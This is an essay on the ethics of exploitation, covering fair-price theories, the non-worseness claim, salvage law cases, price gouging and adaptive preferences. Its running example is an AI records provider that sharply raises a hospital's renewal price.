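A deal can be unfair even if both sides validly consent to it. The provider may have a right to the hospital's 200 and still have exploited the hospital by charging so much.

In moral philosophy, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of her. The advantage must be unfair, since a chess player who exploits a gap in his opponent's defence does nothing wrong. The exploiter must also gain something. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race wrongs her, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be odd to say he exploits her, since he gets nothing from her.

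Some exploitation harms its victims, as when a slave owner profits from his slaves and leaves them far worse off than if they had never met him. Mutually advantageous exploitation is more puzzling, because the victim is better off than she would be with no deal.

### The price of a bottle of water

A hiker is lost in the desert and will die without water. A man comes by and sells her a bottle for $1,000. She is much better off than if he had walked past. But if a fair price would have been $10, she is also $990 worse off than she would have been after a fair sale. Most people who think the man exploited her have the second comparison in mind.

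Anyone who uses the second comparison has to say what a fair price is. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson thinks that an exploiter must also believe, or be negligent in not believing, that his gains wrong the other person. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to blame people for the small unfairnesses in almost every purchase, when usually nobody knows which side has gained too much. A provider that charges five times its old price for the same work could not plausibly claim that it never considered whether the price was unfair.

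### Equal division

The simplest standard is that both sides should gain equally. Suppose an employee's work is worth $10 an hour to her employer, she needs $2 an hour to survive, and he pays her $3. The surplus is $8 an hour, of which he gets $7 and she gets $1. An equal split would give her a wage of $6.

*Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor* (Kuyumcuoğlu 2023) describes a theory by Gordon Sollars and Fred Englander in which each side should receive half the difference between the most the employer would pay and the least the worker would accept. Under this theory, a large company that profits greatly from each worker owes higher wages than a small firm that barely breaks even. The large company's workers could therefore earn more than the small firm's and still be the only ones who are exploited.

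The hiker case is a serious problem for equal division. If the hiker values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, the surplus is about $1 million. She gets $999,000 of it and he gets $1,000. By the standard of equal division, she is exploiting him, and he should have charged about $500,000.

Measuring her gain by what she can actually pay doesn't save the standard. If she has only $2,000, a price of $1,000 splits the gain equally, but half of everything she owns is not a fair price for a bottle of water.

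The mathematician John Nash proposed a more sophisticated rule, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose a woman would sell her phone for $100 or more and a man would pay up to $200. If every dollar matters equally to both, Nash's rule sets the price at $150. Each gains $50, and the product of their gains is 2,500.

Now suppose the seller is short of money, so that the first few dollars matter to her most. If she gains *y* dollars and her welfare rises with the square root of *y*, Nash's solution maximises

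(100 − *y*)√*y*,

which gives *y* = 33⅓ and a price of about $133. She gets less because she needs the money more. This may be a good prediction of how people bargain, but it seems a poor account of fairness.

Nash's rule also takes each side's fallback as given. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the woman is selling her phone on holiday because a burglar has taken everything else from her hotel room. With more time she might get as much as $1,000 for it, but she needs cash now and has found only one buyer. The rule starts from the $100 she would accept in her desperation and doesn't account for the burglary.

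### Wertheimer's competitive price

Wertheimer's test for coercion depended on rights, but in his book *Exploitation* (1996) he judged whether a deal is exploitative by the price that competition would produce. Richard retells one of the book's examples in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*. Joe's car is stuck in a snowstorm, and he would pay up to 100 for a tow. Jane comes across him and would do it for 50, but she would like to charge 100. If a second rescuer, Ann, turned up with the same costs, the two would undercut each other until the price reached 50. Wertheimer thought that 50 is therefore the fair price, even if Ann never comes. On this view, Jane does not exploit Joe by charging 50, although he has no alternative to being rescued.

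The fair price is generally what people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's special vulnerability or poor judgement. This gives a sensible answer about the hiker. Several water sellers in the same desert would compete until the price roughly covered the cost of bringing water there, which might be more than a shop charges but would be far less than $1,000. Equal division raised the fair price to half a million dollars because it counted the value of her life, which does not affect the price here.

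The standard also suggests that 200 is too much for the hospital to pay. Rival providers with the same costs would offer the service for 20 plus some contribution to the cost of developing the system, whether or not the hospital had kept its staff. The size of that contribution is uncertain. AI systems can be expensive to develop and cheap to run, and a price of 20 would cover only the running costs. So the imaginary market must have enough rivals to protect the hospital, but few enough that providers can recover their development costs and stay in business.

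Some goods are hard to imagine in a competitive market. Kuyumcuoğlu describes a collector who needs one rare piece of porcelain to complete his collection, and a shopkeeper who raises its price when she finds out. If many such pieces were for sale, he might not want to collect them. It isn't clear that he has been exploited, and the competitive price doesn't help us decide.

The philosopher Ruth Sample asks why the market price should be fair. Where many workers compete for few jobs, wages may be very low even if no employer has any special power. Jeremy Snyder adds that such a wage may not cover a worker's basic needs. Wertheimer's defenders can reply that the employer is not to blame for what has gone wrong, such as a famine or a corrupt government. *'Relief of oppression'*, a paper about medical research in poor countries, quotes Wertheimer as writing that "justice relates to background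 situations, whereas exploitation relates to transactions". This distinction keeps his theory manageable, but it also means that a worker can be desperately poor because of injustice and have no complaint against the employer who profits from it.

In *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, Kuch argues that competition may even cause exploitation, because firms will sometimes exploit people to stay in business, and other firms then have to do the same or lose business. One of his milder examples is the cheap printer that needs expensive ink, which resembles a records system with a low first price and a high renewal price. His argument is a good reason not to rely on real competition to protect customers. It is a weaker objection to Wertheimer's standard, because buyers in the hypothetical market would know the price of the ink before they bought the printer.

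### Richard on competitive wages

If the competitive price is always fair, an employer in a competitive labour market can't exploit anyone by paying low wages. If any employer could afford to pay more, a rival would already have done so and hired the workers away. On this view, an exploitative wage is a disequilibrium price that more competition would correct. Richard thinks defenders of sweatshops often rely on this idea, even when they appear to rely on the non-worseness claim.

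He tests it with two factories. The first hires workers in the ordinary way and tells them what to do. In the second, workers compete every morning to rent a place on the assembly line. Each buys an unfinished product from the worker before her, buys a screw from one of several competing shops, fastens it, and sells the product to the next worker. Every price is competitive, so by Wertheimer's standard nobody exploits anybody. But everyone spends so much time haggling that the second factory produces much less than the first, and its owners and workers are all poorer. Firms exist partly because they avoid such costs by suspending competition inside the firm. So if more competition always made prices fairer, fairness would require factories to run like the second one, despite the losses to everyone involved.

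Richard argues that efficiency doesn't settle whether a wage is exploitative. He gives the example of a mining company that comes to an isolated village and pays its workers barely enough to live on, though it could easily pay more. No other employer has come, because setting up there is so expensive. If a wage is fair as long as nobody obstructs competition between employers, then this wage is fair. It would be unfair only if the company had kept rivals out, for instance with armed guards or the help of friends in government. Richard argues that anyone who draws the line there is relying on a libertarian view of property rights rather than on efficiency.

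The mining company is the more convincing of his two cases. Wertheimer wanted to exclude special vulnerabilities, and he can do that without turning every task into an auction. He could also say that the mining wage is unfair because several companies would have bid it up. But then he has to imagine a village that is easier to reach than the real one, and it is hard to say why he should imagine away its remoteness but not its poverty. The hospital raises the same difficulty if it has only one provider because nobody else has found it worthwhile to build a rival system.

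### Locke's corn and anchor

The English philosopher John Locke considered similar cases in *Venditio*, a short essay from the late seventeenth century. *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2013) sets out his examples. In one, a merchant from Danzig sends one ship of corn to Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine, and another to Ostend, about twenty miles away. He charges 20 shillings a bushel in Dunkirk and 5 in Ostend. Locke thought this was just, provided that everyone in Dunkirk paid the same. He argued that if the merchant charged less than the going rate, other people would buy his corn and resell it for 20 shillings, so the hungry would be no better off. He also argued that merchants who could not make up for bad voyages with good ones would soon stop trading.

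Locke judged differently the case of a ship that has lost its anchors and meets another with one to spare. He held that the second ship's master may not charge more because the first is in distress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Locke meant that the master should charge the usual market price. If anchors normally cost £100, it would be unjust to demand £5,000. Guzmán and Munger read Locke as saying that the just price is whatever the anchor is worth to the seller, given the length of his voyage, the season and the seas he has to cross, regardless of the price in the nearest port.

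On their reading, the buyer gets the entire surplus. In their example, a farmer is fond of his horse and values it at £40, though similar horses cost £20 at market. A stranger who has no time to go to the market would pay £70. The just price is £40, so the stranger gains £30 and the farmer gains nothing. By the same rule, the provider should charge the hospital 20, if that covers the full cost of providing the service.

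Guzmán and Munger think this is too strict for ordinary bargaining. If only one butcher in Dunkirk still has meat, he probably doesn't have to sell it at cost, though he isn't entitled to charge whatever he can get. Desperate buyers usually pay more, but they suggest that the highest just price falls as the buyer becomes more desperate, until it reaches the seller's own valuation.

Locke's rule that a seller must treat all buyers alike is close to Hayek's remedy for monopoly. Under Locke's rule, the provider would have to charge everyone 100 or less as long as it wanted customers who still had their records staff.

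### Respect and past injustice

Sample argues that exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they deal with. They may do this by neglecting someone's basic needs, by taking advantage of an injustice she has suffered, or by treating something that should not be for sale as a commodity. The man in the desert saw a person dying of thirst and treated her need as a chance to make money. That lack of respect explains what is wrong with his conduct better than any calculation of how the two divided the gains.

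Sample's theory is less helpful for setting prices. Two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and a buyer can pay a rich man an unfairly low price for his yacht. It is also unclear how much someone should pay for an apple if the price has to meet the seller's needs. The hospital's patients need their records kept, but the system would keep them equally well at 60 or at 200. The theory would distinguish the two prices mainly if the extra money came out of patient care.

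The philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation depends on past injustice. In his account, one person exploits another if an earlier injustice makes their deal better for him and worse for her than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a worker earns $2 an hour. On this view, her employer exploits her if he can pay so little only because someone unjustly deprived her of other work, but not if there is simply little demand for her skills.

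By this test, a rescuer does not exploit a hiker who got lost through her own carelessness, however much he charges her. The hospital is not exploited either, since nobody wronged it. Zwolinski objects that a rescuer who demands everything such a hiker owns clearly exploits her. He also denies that profiting from an injustice is always exploitation. If an arsonist burns down a woman's house and a builder charges her the normal price to rebuild it, the builder has done nothing wrong.

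Steiner's side can answer that people would take foolish risks if others always had to rescue them cheaply. But that supports only a compromise, in which careless people may have to pay more, within limits. The compromise seems right for the hospital. Its managers chose to dismiss their staff, which may justify some increase in the price, but it doesn't follow that the provider may charge whatever they can be made to pay. (Nicholas Vrousalis would drop unfairness from the definition altogether and look instead at whether the provider enriches itself by dominating the hospital.)

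### Where the division starts

The price of the hospital's service depends on the provider's cost, the hospital's fallback cost, and *b*, the share of the surplus that goes to the provider:

price = cost + *b* × (fallback cost − cost).

The first contract's price of 40 gave the provider a quarter of the surplus, since 20 + ¼ × (100 − 20) = 40. At the renewal the fallback cost is 300, so a provider that still took a quarter would charge 20 + ¼ × (300 − 20) = 90. The table lists the price for several shares of the surplus.

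| Provider's share of the surplus | Price when fallback costs 100 | Price when fallback costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One quarter | 40 | 90 |
| One half | 60 | 160 |
| About 64% | 71 | 200 |

The provider's actual demand of 200 is 160 more than the old price. The hospital's worse fallback accounts for 50 of this increase, and the provider's larger share accounts for the other 110. Even a provider that never asked for more than a quarter would gain 50 a year if the hospital lost its staff, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount each year to cause the loss, for example by discouraging the managers from keeping a few experienced clerks. With an equal split, it would gain 100 a year.

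An equal split of the surplus at the renewal would set the price at 160 and give each side a gain of 140. That price is lower than 200, but it is still 60 a year more than the hospital would be paying if it had never stopped keeping its records by hand. The hospital is worse off in this way whenever the provider's share is more than two sevenths, because the price is then above the 100 a year that keeping records by hand would cost. If the two sides had split the surplus equally from the beginning, the hospital would have paid 60 a year for three years and 160 a year after that, and its early savings would be gone by the end of the fifth year.

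The two sides are dividing 280, but only 80 of that is a saving compared with keeping records by hand. The other 200 is the extra cost of rebuilding a department the hospital used to have. The provider didn't dismiss the staff, but it has done nothing to earn half of that 200.

It is simpler to correct this by keeping the equal split and measuring the surplus from a fair starting point than by lowering the provider's share. To bring the renewal price down to 60, the share would have to fall from a half to a seventh, and then to a tenth if the fallback cost rose to 420. If the starting point is instead the 100 that the hospital would have paid without the system, an equal split keeps the price at 60 however dependent the hospital becomes, and the provider no longer gains by making it more dependent. The tourist with the phone needs the same correction, because an equal split that starts from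 her position after the burglary lets the buyer profit from the theft.

The fair starting point won't always be the position before the deal. If the provider told the managers from the outset that 40 was an introductory price, it may fairly recover the 20 a year it gave up for three years compared with an equal split. That would justify charging 80 instead of 60 for the next three years, which is still less than half of what it is asking.

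## Charging the desperate for help

The provider could answer that it was free to leave when the contract ran out, which would have cost the hospital 300. Instead it offered another year for 200, and it could ask how saving a customer 100 can be worse than saving it nothing.

### The non-worseness claim

This defence relies on the non-worseness claim. As an argument, it runs:

1. The seller may permissibly refuse to deal with the buyer.
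2. A deal would leave both of them better off than no deal, both agree to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. So the deal cannot be morally worse than refusing.

Berkey notes in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* that writers differ over whether to include the conditions about agreement and harm to others in the non-worseness claim. Landstrom quotes Berkey's stronger version, on which a deal of this kind can never be wrongful exploitation. In *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, Guzmán and Munger (2019) take non-worseness to imply that every voluntary and mutually beneficial exchange is permissible, and try to balance this against their concern that exchange be truly voluntary.

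According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation doubt the claim that charging a desperate person for help is no worse than ignoring her. It also points out that the claim, even if true, needn't excuse anyone, because ignoring her may be worse than we thought.

The non-worseness claim has odd results outside business. Hughes (2019) points out that it would excuse someone who neglects a romantic partner, provided the partner knew what to expect. It would also excuse a dentist who fits a crown carelessly, if the patient had agreed to poor work and a bad crown was better than none. The dentist was free to turn the patient away, but most people think that once he starts he has to do the job properly. A defender could reply that dentists and partners have special duties that ordinary sellers don't. Even if they do, the defender still has to show that charging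 a fair price isn't one of a seller's duties, which the claim was supposed to establish.

### Ferguson's paradox

Suppose Alice would sell an apple for $1 or more and Bob would pay up to $2.50. The fair price is $1.50, but Alice asks for $2. Benjamin Ferguson's "paradox of exploitation" is that the following claims are all plausible and cannot all be true:

- It is wrong for Alice to sell the apple at an unfair price.
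- It is permissible for her to keep it.
- A permissible act is always morally better than a wrong one.
- A consensual deal that benefits both sides is not morally worse than no deal.

If keeping the apple is permissible and selling it for $2 is wrong, then keeping it must be better than selling it. But Alice gains $1 and Bob gains 50 cents from a sale at $2, so the non-worseness claim implies that keeping the apple is not better.

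We could avoid this problem by accepting that Alice may charge $2. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many standard cases of exploitation are not wrong, because the exploited person validly consents and valid consent makes an act permissible. Bob's consent seems to permit Alice to keep his $2. But she chose to ask for the money before he agreed, so it is less clear that his consent excuses her for asking.

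We could also say that Alice has to sell. That is hard to believe about apples, but much easier to believe about water in a desert.

Ferguson weakens the non-worseness claim. In his version, if any consensual deals would benefit both sides, at least one of them is better than no deal. He can then rank the fair sale first, no sale second and the unfair sale last. Alice does not have to sell, but if she does, she must sell fairly. Her unfair sale is worse than no sale only because she could have charged less.

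This captures what many people think about exploitation, but it has an awkward consequence for Bob, who would rather pay $2 than go without. If 200 is an unfair price for the hospital's service, Ferguson's ranking implies that it would be morally better for the provider to leave, even though that would make the managers worse off by leaving them with a bill for 300.

The remaining response is to deny that a permissible act is always better than a wrong one. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines a building that is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save them only by suffering terrible harm himself, so it is permissible for him to stay outside. But if he goes in, he can save both as easily as one, so it would be wrong to save only one. Yet that wrong act is surely better than the permissible act of saving neither.

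Ferguson thinks that if a moral theory forbids an act that is better than one it allows, the point of its prohibitions is hard to explain. In Horton's case the explanation seems simple. Nobody has to make so great a sacrifice for a stranger, but someone who is already making it has no excuse for leaving a child behind. Alice likewise needs no excuse for keeping her apple, but if she sells it, her only reason for charging $2 is that she wants more than her fair share.

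If this is right, the provider may do more good by charging 200 than by leaving, and still wrong the hospital by not charging less. Anyone considering intervention should judge these two points separately. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that we should sometimes allow a wrong to do more good. A regulator who could ban the price of 200 but not get the hospital a lower one would have a good reason to leave the deal alone.

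### When refusing is wrong

The non-worseness claim does not apply to a seller who has a duty to help, because he may not refuse. The *International Convention on Salvage, 1989* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1996) imposes such a duty on a ship's master, who must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, so far as he can do so without serious danger to his ship and the people on it. The people he saves do not have to pay him under the treaty, although national law may provide otherwise.

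The duty covers people but not their property. A captain who passes a drifting ship with nobody aboard does not breach it, and if he saves the ship, he can claim a reward. If he saves lives while others save the ship or its cargo, he is entitled to a fair share of their reward, so the law gives him some incentive to attend to the people first.

On land the limits are less clear. A man who meets a hiker dying of thirst can hand over a spare bottle of water and lose almost nothing, so he can't defend charging $1,000 for it by saying that he might have walked past. If he needs the water to get out of the desert alive, he may keep it. It is harder to say what he must do if helping would mean two days' travel or losing his only chance of a job.

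Someone with a duty to help may still be entitled to charge for it. An emergency doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient, for example, may be entitled to bill him afterward. But the duty changes the fallback. If the hiker is entitled to the water whether or not the two agree on a price, the seller can't bargain as if she would die by refusing his offer. There is then no $1 million surplus to bargain over, and the only question left is what it cost him to help.

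The provider has no general duty to keep the hospital's records year after year. But if switching the system off overnight would endanger patients, the provider could hardly be free to do so, or to charge whatever the managers would pay to prevent it.

### The pilgrims on the rock

In 1876, the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which a rescuer had set his price before helping. The steamship *Medina* was carrying 550 pilgrims from Sumatra to Jeddah when she ran onto Parkin Rock in the Red Sea. The pilgrims and crew took refuge on the rock, which was only six feet above the water and had barely enough room for them to stand. The master of another ship, the *Timor*, answered their distress signals but refused to take the pilgrims to Jeddah for less than £4,000. The *Medina*'s master signed an agreement to pay it.

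His ship's owners later refused to pay, and the *Timor*'s owners sued. The trial court set the agreement aside as inequitable but awarded them £1,800 for the rescue. The Court of Appeal upheld both decisions. The judges thought £4,000 was exorbitant for a rescue that had been neither difficult nor dangerous for the *Timor*. If the master had refused, he would have been responsible for leaving 550 people at risk of drowning. Lord Justice Brett called this "compulsion to the mind of any honest man".

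The judges said that courts should ordinarily uphold a salvage agreement, even one made in danger, but they treated the huge gap between the price and the service as a sign that something had gone wrong. The pilgrims had certainly wanted the rescue, so the court still awarded the *Timor* payment for it, but replaced the agreed price with one of its own. The same division seemed right for the surgeon who demands half his patient's future earnings, since her consent permits the operation without settling the fee.

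The buyers of a wrecked ship's cargo tried a different defence in the US Supreme Court's *Post et al. v. Jones et al*. In August 1849, the American whaling ship *Richmond* ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait with a nearly full cargo. The nearest safe port was 5,000 miles away, and the crew expected winter within about three weeks. Their only hope was the other whaling ships nearby. The *Richmond*'s master held an auction, where the wreck sold for $5 and the masters of those ships bought as much of the whale oil and bone as they wanted.

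When two of the ships got home, the *Richmond*'s owners sued for the cargo. The buyers' lawyer argued that the sale was honest and that the goods had been nearly worthless where they lay. The court accepted that a master may sell a ship and its cargo in an emergency, but only where buyers with money compete with one another. It refused to recognise a sale in which someone who could save the crew and cargo "prefers to drive a bargain with the master". It therefore treated the buyers as salvors (rescuers of property), who kept half the proceeds plus a payment for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York.

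The auction lacked the competition that makes market prices worth respecting. Wertheimer's account of a fair price addresses the same problem by imagining what the price would be if there were competitors. The court instead asked what reward the service deserved. It also rejected the customary rule that salvors of an abandoned ship should get between a third and a half of what they save, because an adequate reward depends on the circumstances.

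### Paying rescuers to be ready

Under the 1989 treaty, a court may cancel or change a salvage contract if someone agreed to unfair terms under the influence of danger. It may also do so if the payment is far too large or too small for the work, so the rule protects rescuers as well as the people they rescue. Where the parties have not agreed on a price, the court sets a reward "with a view to encouraging salvage operations". It considers the value of what the salvors saved, the danger, their skill, time and expenses, the risks they ran, how quickly they came, and how well prepared they were. The reward can't exceed the value of the property they saved.

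Two further rules deal with rescuers who already owed the help or caused the need for it. A salvor gets no reward for doing only what an earlier contract required, so a tug's crew can't abandon a tow in a storm and then charge extra to resume it. A salvor may also lose some or all of his payment if his own fault made the rescue necessary, which is roughly what the man who removed the life jacket deserves.

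A recent case shows how these factors determine an award. In November 2023, the tanker *Stela* ran onto a breakwater at Rotterdam. A tug that happened to be a mile away arrived about five minutes later, attached a line, waited until it was safe to pull, and then freed the ship within a few minutes. The job took about 45 minutes. The ship and its cargo were worth about €2.35 million. Davison (2025), in *SD Rebel BV & Anor v Elise Tankschiffahrt KG*, called it "a very simple operation" and set the award at £90,000, with the owners of the ship and the cargo each paying a share.

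The £90,000 pays partly for keeping the tug's operator ready for accidents. It may look like a worse bargain than the pilgrims got, because the tug ran no particular risk and its owners claimed no particular expenses. But the operator keeps a large fleet, trained salvage masters and emergency equipment in port, most of which it did not need that day. Replacing one stock of its oil-spill chemicals costs between £50,000 and £60,000, even if they were never used. If customers paid only for the minutes of work, nobody could afford to keep all this ready.

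Fixing an award is inexact, and Davison called it "a single, impressionistic exercise". ExxonMobil, which owned the cargo, had already settled its share on the assumption that the whole rescue was worth £150,000. The judge gave that figure little weight because the company may have wanted to avoid legal costs and had probably settled when a leak still seemed possible. Even so, a large, well-advised company was willing to pay at a rate two thirds higher than the court thought proper.

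Ships in trouble can also agree to a rescue without agreeing on its price. Under the usual contract, Lloyd's Open Form, an arbitrator sets the payment if the parties can't settle it afterwards. The captain gets help at once, and the salvor can't use the emergency to demand more money. Such a contract would have helped the pilgrims on the rock, provided that the *Timor*'s master trusted the arbitrator to set a fair payment.

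Setting rewards too low, or for the wrong thing, can leave people without help. The International Maritime Organization's *International Convention on Salvage* explains that under the older rule of "no cure, no pay", a salvor got nothing for towing a leaking tanker away from a vulnerable coast if he failed to save the ship or its cargo. So salvors had little reason to try when success was unlikely. Under the 1989 treaty, a salvor who works on a ship that threatens the environment can recover his expenses even if he doesn't save the ship. If he prevents or reduces environmental damage, a court can add up to 30% of those expenses, and in some cases up to 100%.

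It is less clear whether present rewards are high enough. The International Salvage Union's *ISU salvage industry statistics 2025* puts its members' average income under Lloyd's Open Form at 7% of the value saved. Their gross revenue fell from $406 million in 2024 to $190 million in 2025, mostly because income from wreck removal dropped from $205 million to $46 million. Their other income fell by 28%, from $201 million to $144 million. The union speaks for salvors, who want to be paid more, and one bad year doesn't show that low awards drive them out of business. But several firms have left or merged, and Davison accepted that the falling number of salvors was a reason to reward those who remain.

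### Selling generators after a hurricane

After a disaster, sellers of water, fuel or generators often raise their prices sharply. Critics call this price gouging, and many American states restrict it. Zwolinski defended the practice in 2008. He argued that a trader who drives a lorry full of generators to a stricken town and charges double helps everyone who buys one, while people who stay at home help nobody, yet we usually don't blame them. He also argued that high prices encourage people to buy only what they need and give outsiders a reason to bring more supplies.

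Snyder replied that when prices are high, essential goods go to the people who can pay for them, who may not be the people who need them most. He thought sellers of essentials should care about fair access as well as total supply.

An invented example shows how much depends on supply. A hurricane cuts power to a town where generators usually cost $600, and 100 households now want one. The local shop has 20. Traders from elsewhere could bring 50 more at a cost of $900 each, including their time and risk, and another 30 from further away at $1,200 each.

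| Highest legal price | Generators for sale |
|---|---|
| $660 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 70 |
| $1,250 | 100 |
| No limit | 100 |

A price limit of $660 leaves 80 households without generators. But a limit of $1,250 doesn't reduce the supply, and it protects buyers if only a few traders turn up and try to charge $2,000. If the only bridge is down and no trader can get in, the town has 20 generators whatever the price. A higher price then only affects who gets them and how much the shopkeeper makes.

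Even so, the hope of a high price might lead the shopkeeper to stock 40 generators before the next hurricane. That would be a benefit, like the tug's readiness, and a reason to let him charge something extra even when the bridge is down. The argument doesn't apply to a speculator who buys all 20 at $600 on the first morning and resells them that afternoon at $1,200. He hasn't added any generators to the supply, and he leaves the households that could have bought from the shop worse off, so his resales don't meet the non-worseness claim's condition that a deal harm nobody else.

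Suppose one household needs to keep insulin cold and has only $700. At $1,200 it gets no generator, which is Snyder's worry. Under a $660 price cap it can afford one, but only if it reaches the shop before 80 others. Neither prices nor queues reliably favour the people in greatest need. The town could do better if it let traders charge $1,200 and paid the difference for households with a medical need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general idea to Allen Wood, who suggested that a state can give vulnerable people the resources to avoid exploitation instead of forbidding it.

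A limit on the price of generators drives sellers away only if it is below their costs, and the same is true of a cap on the hospital's renewal price. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly what it costs to supply the help. That is difficult to estimate in the first days after a hurricane and much easier for a yearly software contract.

### What the extra money buys

The best test of a high price is whether the help would have come for less, counting the cost of being ready and the risk that nobody would need it. A trader passes this test if he charges $1,200 because the journey costs him that much, but the *Timor*'s master fails it because he had already reached the rock and could have taken the pilgrims to Jeddah without danger for far less than £4,000.

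By this test, the provider can't justify its price just by showing that the hospital gains from the renewal. It would still earn 40 above its running costs if it charged 60, so it has to justify charging the other 140. It might need part of that money to recover what it spent on developing the system, or to insure against years when customers leave. A price of 200 might also attract a rival, which would eventually help the hospital. But if a rival needs two years to build a system and move the records across, it will come too late to help with this renewal.

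## Preferences that adapt to having few options

The hospital's managers may pay 200 for the renewal and still wish they had their old records staff back. Suppose that after a few more renewals they come to think paper records were always a nuisance. They wouldn't take the old department back even for free, and they sign the next contract gladly. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to having few options. Philosophers disagree about how much consent is worth when it rests on such a preference.

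### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of that name. In the fable, a fox finds that he can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the fox to challenge utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, shutting the fox out of the vineyard would not harm him, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he would never get any, so his indifference is a poor reason for shutting him out.

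Many people who make do with little have not adapted their preferences in this sense. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a fox who goes off to eat something else but still thinks the grapes are sweet. He has settled for second best. Enoch also imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. If she finds that she has too little talent for music and chooses philosophy over law, her ranking hasn't changed. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now choose it even if she could write great music. If she turns against composing because she learns how badly it pays, her new preference isn't adaptive, because she is responding to a fact about the career itself.

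Elster did not object to people who deliberately fit their wants to their circumstances, as the Stoics advised. He called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, but he struggled to say how it differs from what the fox does. Being conscious of the change can't be the whole difference. Colburn points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that people form many of their preferences unconsciously, including the ordinary wish to eat or sleep. A person's approval of her new wants isn't enough either. In Marilyn Friedman's example, a wife brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to having no other life open to her.

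Colburn's own answer is that the fox's change of mind depends on his not knowing its cause. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if he realises he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Colburn compares him to filmgoers who want ice cream because the cinema flashed single frames of it on the screen. By contrast, the teenager can know why she is training herself to care more about philosophy, and the training can still work.

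Preferences can also change through learning, as when someone tries olives and comes to like them because of how they taste. A rough test for telling learning from sour grapes is to give the lost option back. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey observes that people who have worked up a dislike of a lover or a promotion they couldn't have tend to lose that dislike quickly once the option becomes available. A preference based on learning should remain when the option returns. But the test misses some adaptation, because people can also truly stop wanting what they can't get. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and thinks it is often wise, since it spares people years of frustration.

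### Satisfied with very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought the idea into debates about poverty and the position of women. If deprived people learn to want only what they expect to get, a government that measures their satisfaction will overestimate how well they are doing. Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

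In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. In a 2001 article of the same title, Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she relies instead on a list of central capabilities that everyone should have.

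Vasanti lacked the idea that she had a right not to be beaten. Her case is not quite like the fox's, because she never decided that a life without beatings would be unpleasant. A survey question about whether her marriage was painful might have detected the problem, but a question about whether anybody was violating her rights would have missed it.

Serene Khader's definition covers both kinds of case. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing, and if we believe the person might change it after examining it and living in better conditions. She denies that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious, or that they must involve thinking less of a lost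 option.

A woman might go hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, because women in her community commonly do so. Khader counts her preference as adaptive even if she has thought about it carefully and has good reasons for it, such as keeping her place in the family. The teenager's preference for philosophy is not adaptive, since philosophers can live perfectly well. The part of the definition about change implies that others should treat the hungry woman as someone they can reason with and offer better conditions, rather than as someone whose mind no longer works. A difficulty with this account is that somebody has to decide what basic flourishing includes. It is easy to say that it includes enough food, but much harder to say whether it includes close friends.

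### Three people at a closed counter

None of this yet shows that consent based on an adaptive preference is defective. Enoch offers an argument that some of it is:

1. Consent has the power to make acts permissible largely because it lets people live by their own deep commitments.
2. A preference that injustice has produced in someone is not fully her own.
3. So consent that rests on such a preference may lack some or all of its usual power.

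The argument does not apply to the fox in the original fable, because nobody wronged him. It would apply if he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away. Enoch adds that the injustice must shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano and the man comes to love playing it, his love of the piano is still his own. Enoch also thinks it doesn't matter who committed the injustice. If someone lied to the teenager about her musical talent and she therefore gives her instruments to a friend, her consent may be defective even though the friend didn't lie.

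Suppose a city closes the counter at its benefits office. Claimants must now apply through an AI system and let it read their bank statements, which the clerks never asked to see. Three claimants, Joan, Tariq and Mel, all agree.

Joan always hated dealing with clerks and would have used the system anyway. The closure didn't produce her preference, so Enoch's argument gives no reason to doubt her consent. On Olsaretti's account she also agrees voluntarily, since the lack of an alternative isn't why she agrees. But the case might be different if she hated the counter because its clerks had humiliated her for years. Her preference would then have an unjust history, even though it is older than the closure.

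Tariq used to like the clerks at the city's benefits counter. A year later he thinks they were slow and nosy, and he says he wouldn't go back. This is an adaptive preference by Elster's definition. Colburn would doubt that the preference is independent if Tariq could keep it only by not noticing why he has it. For Enoch, the validity of Tariq's consent depends on whether closing the counter wronged him. If the city closed it unlawfully, to discourage claims, his consent may be defective. If the city closed it fairly, to save money, Enoch's argument gives no reason to doubt his consent. Khader's definition probably doesn't apply, because people can flourish without benefits clerks. It could apply if Tariq has also come to accept losing money he needs for food.

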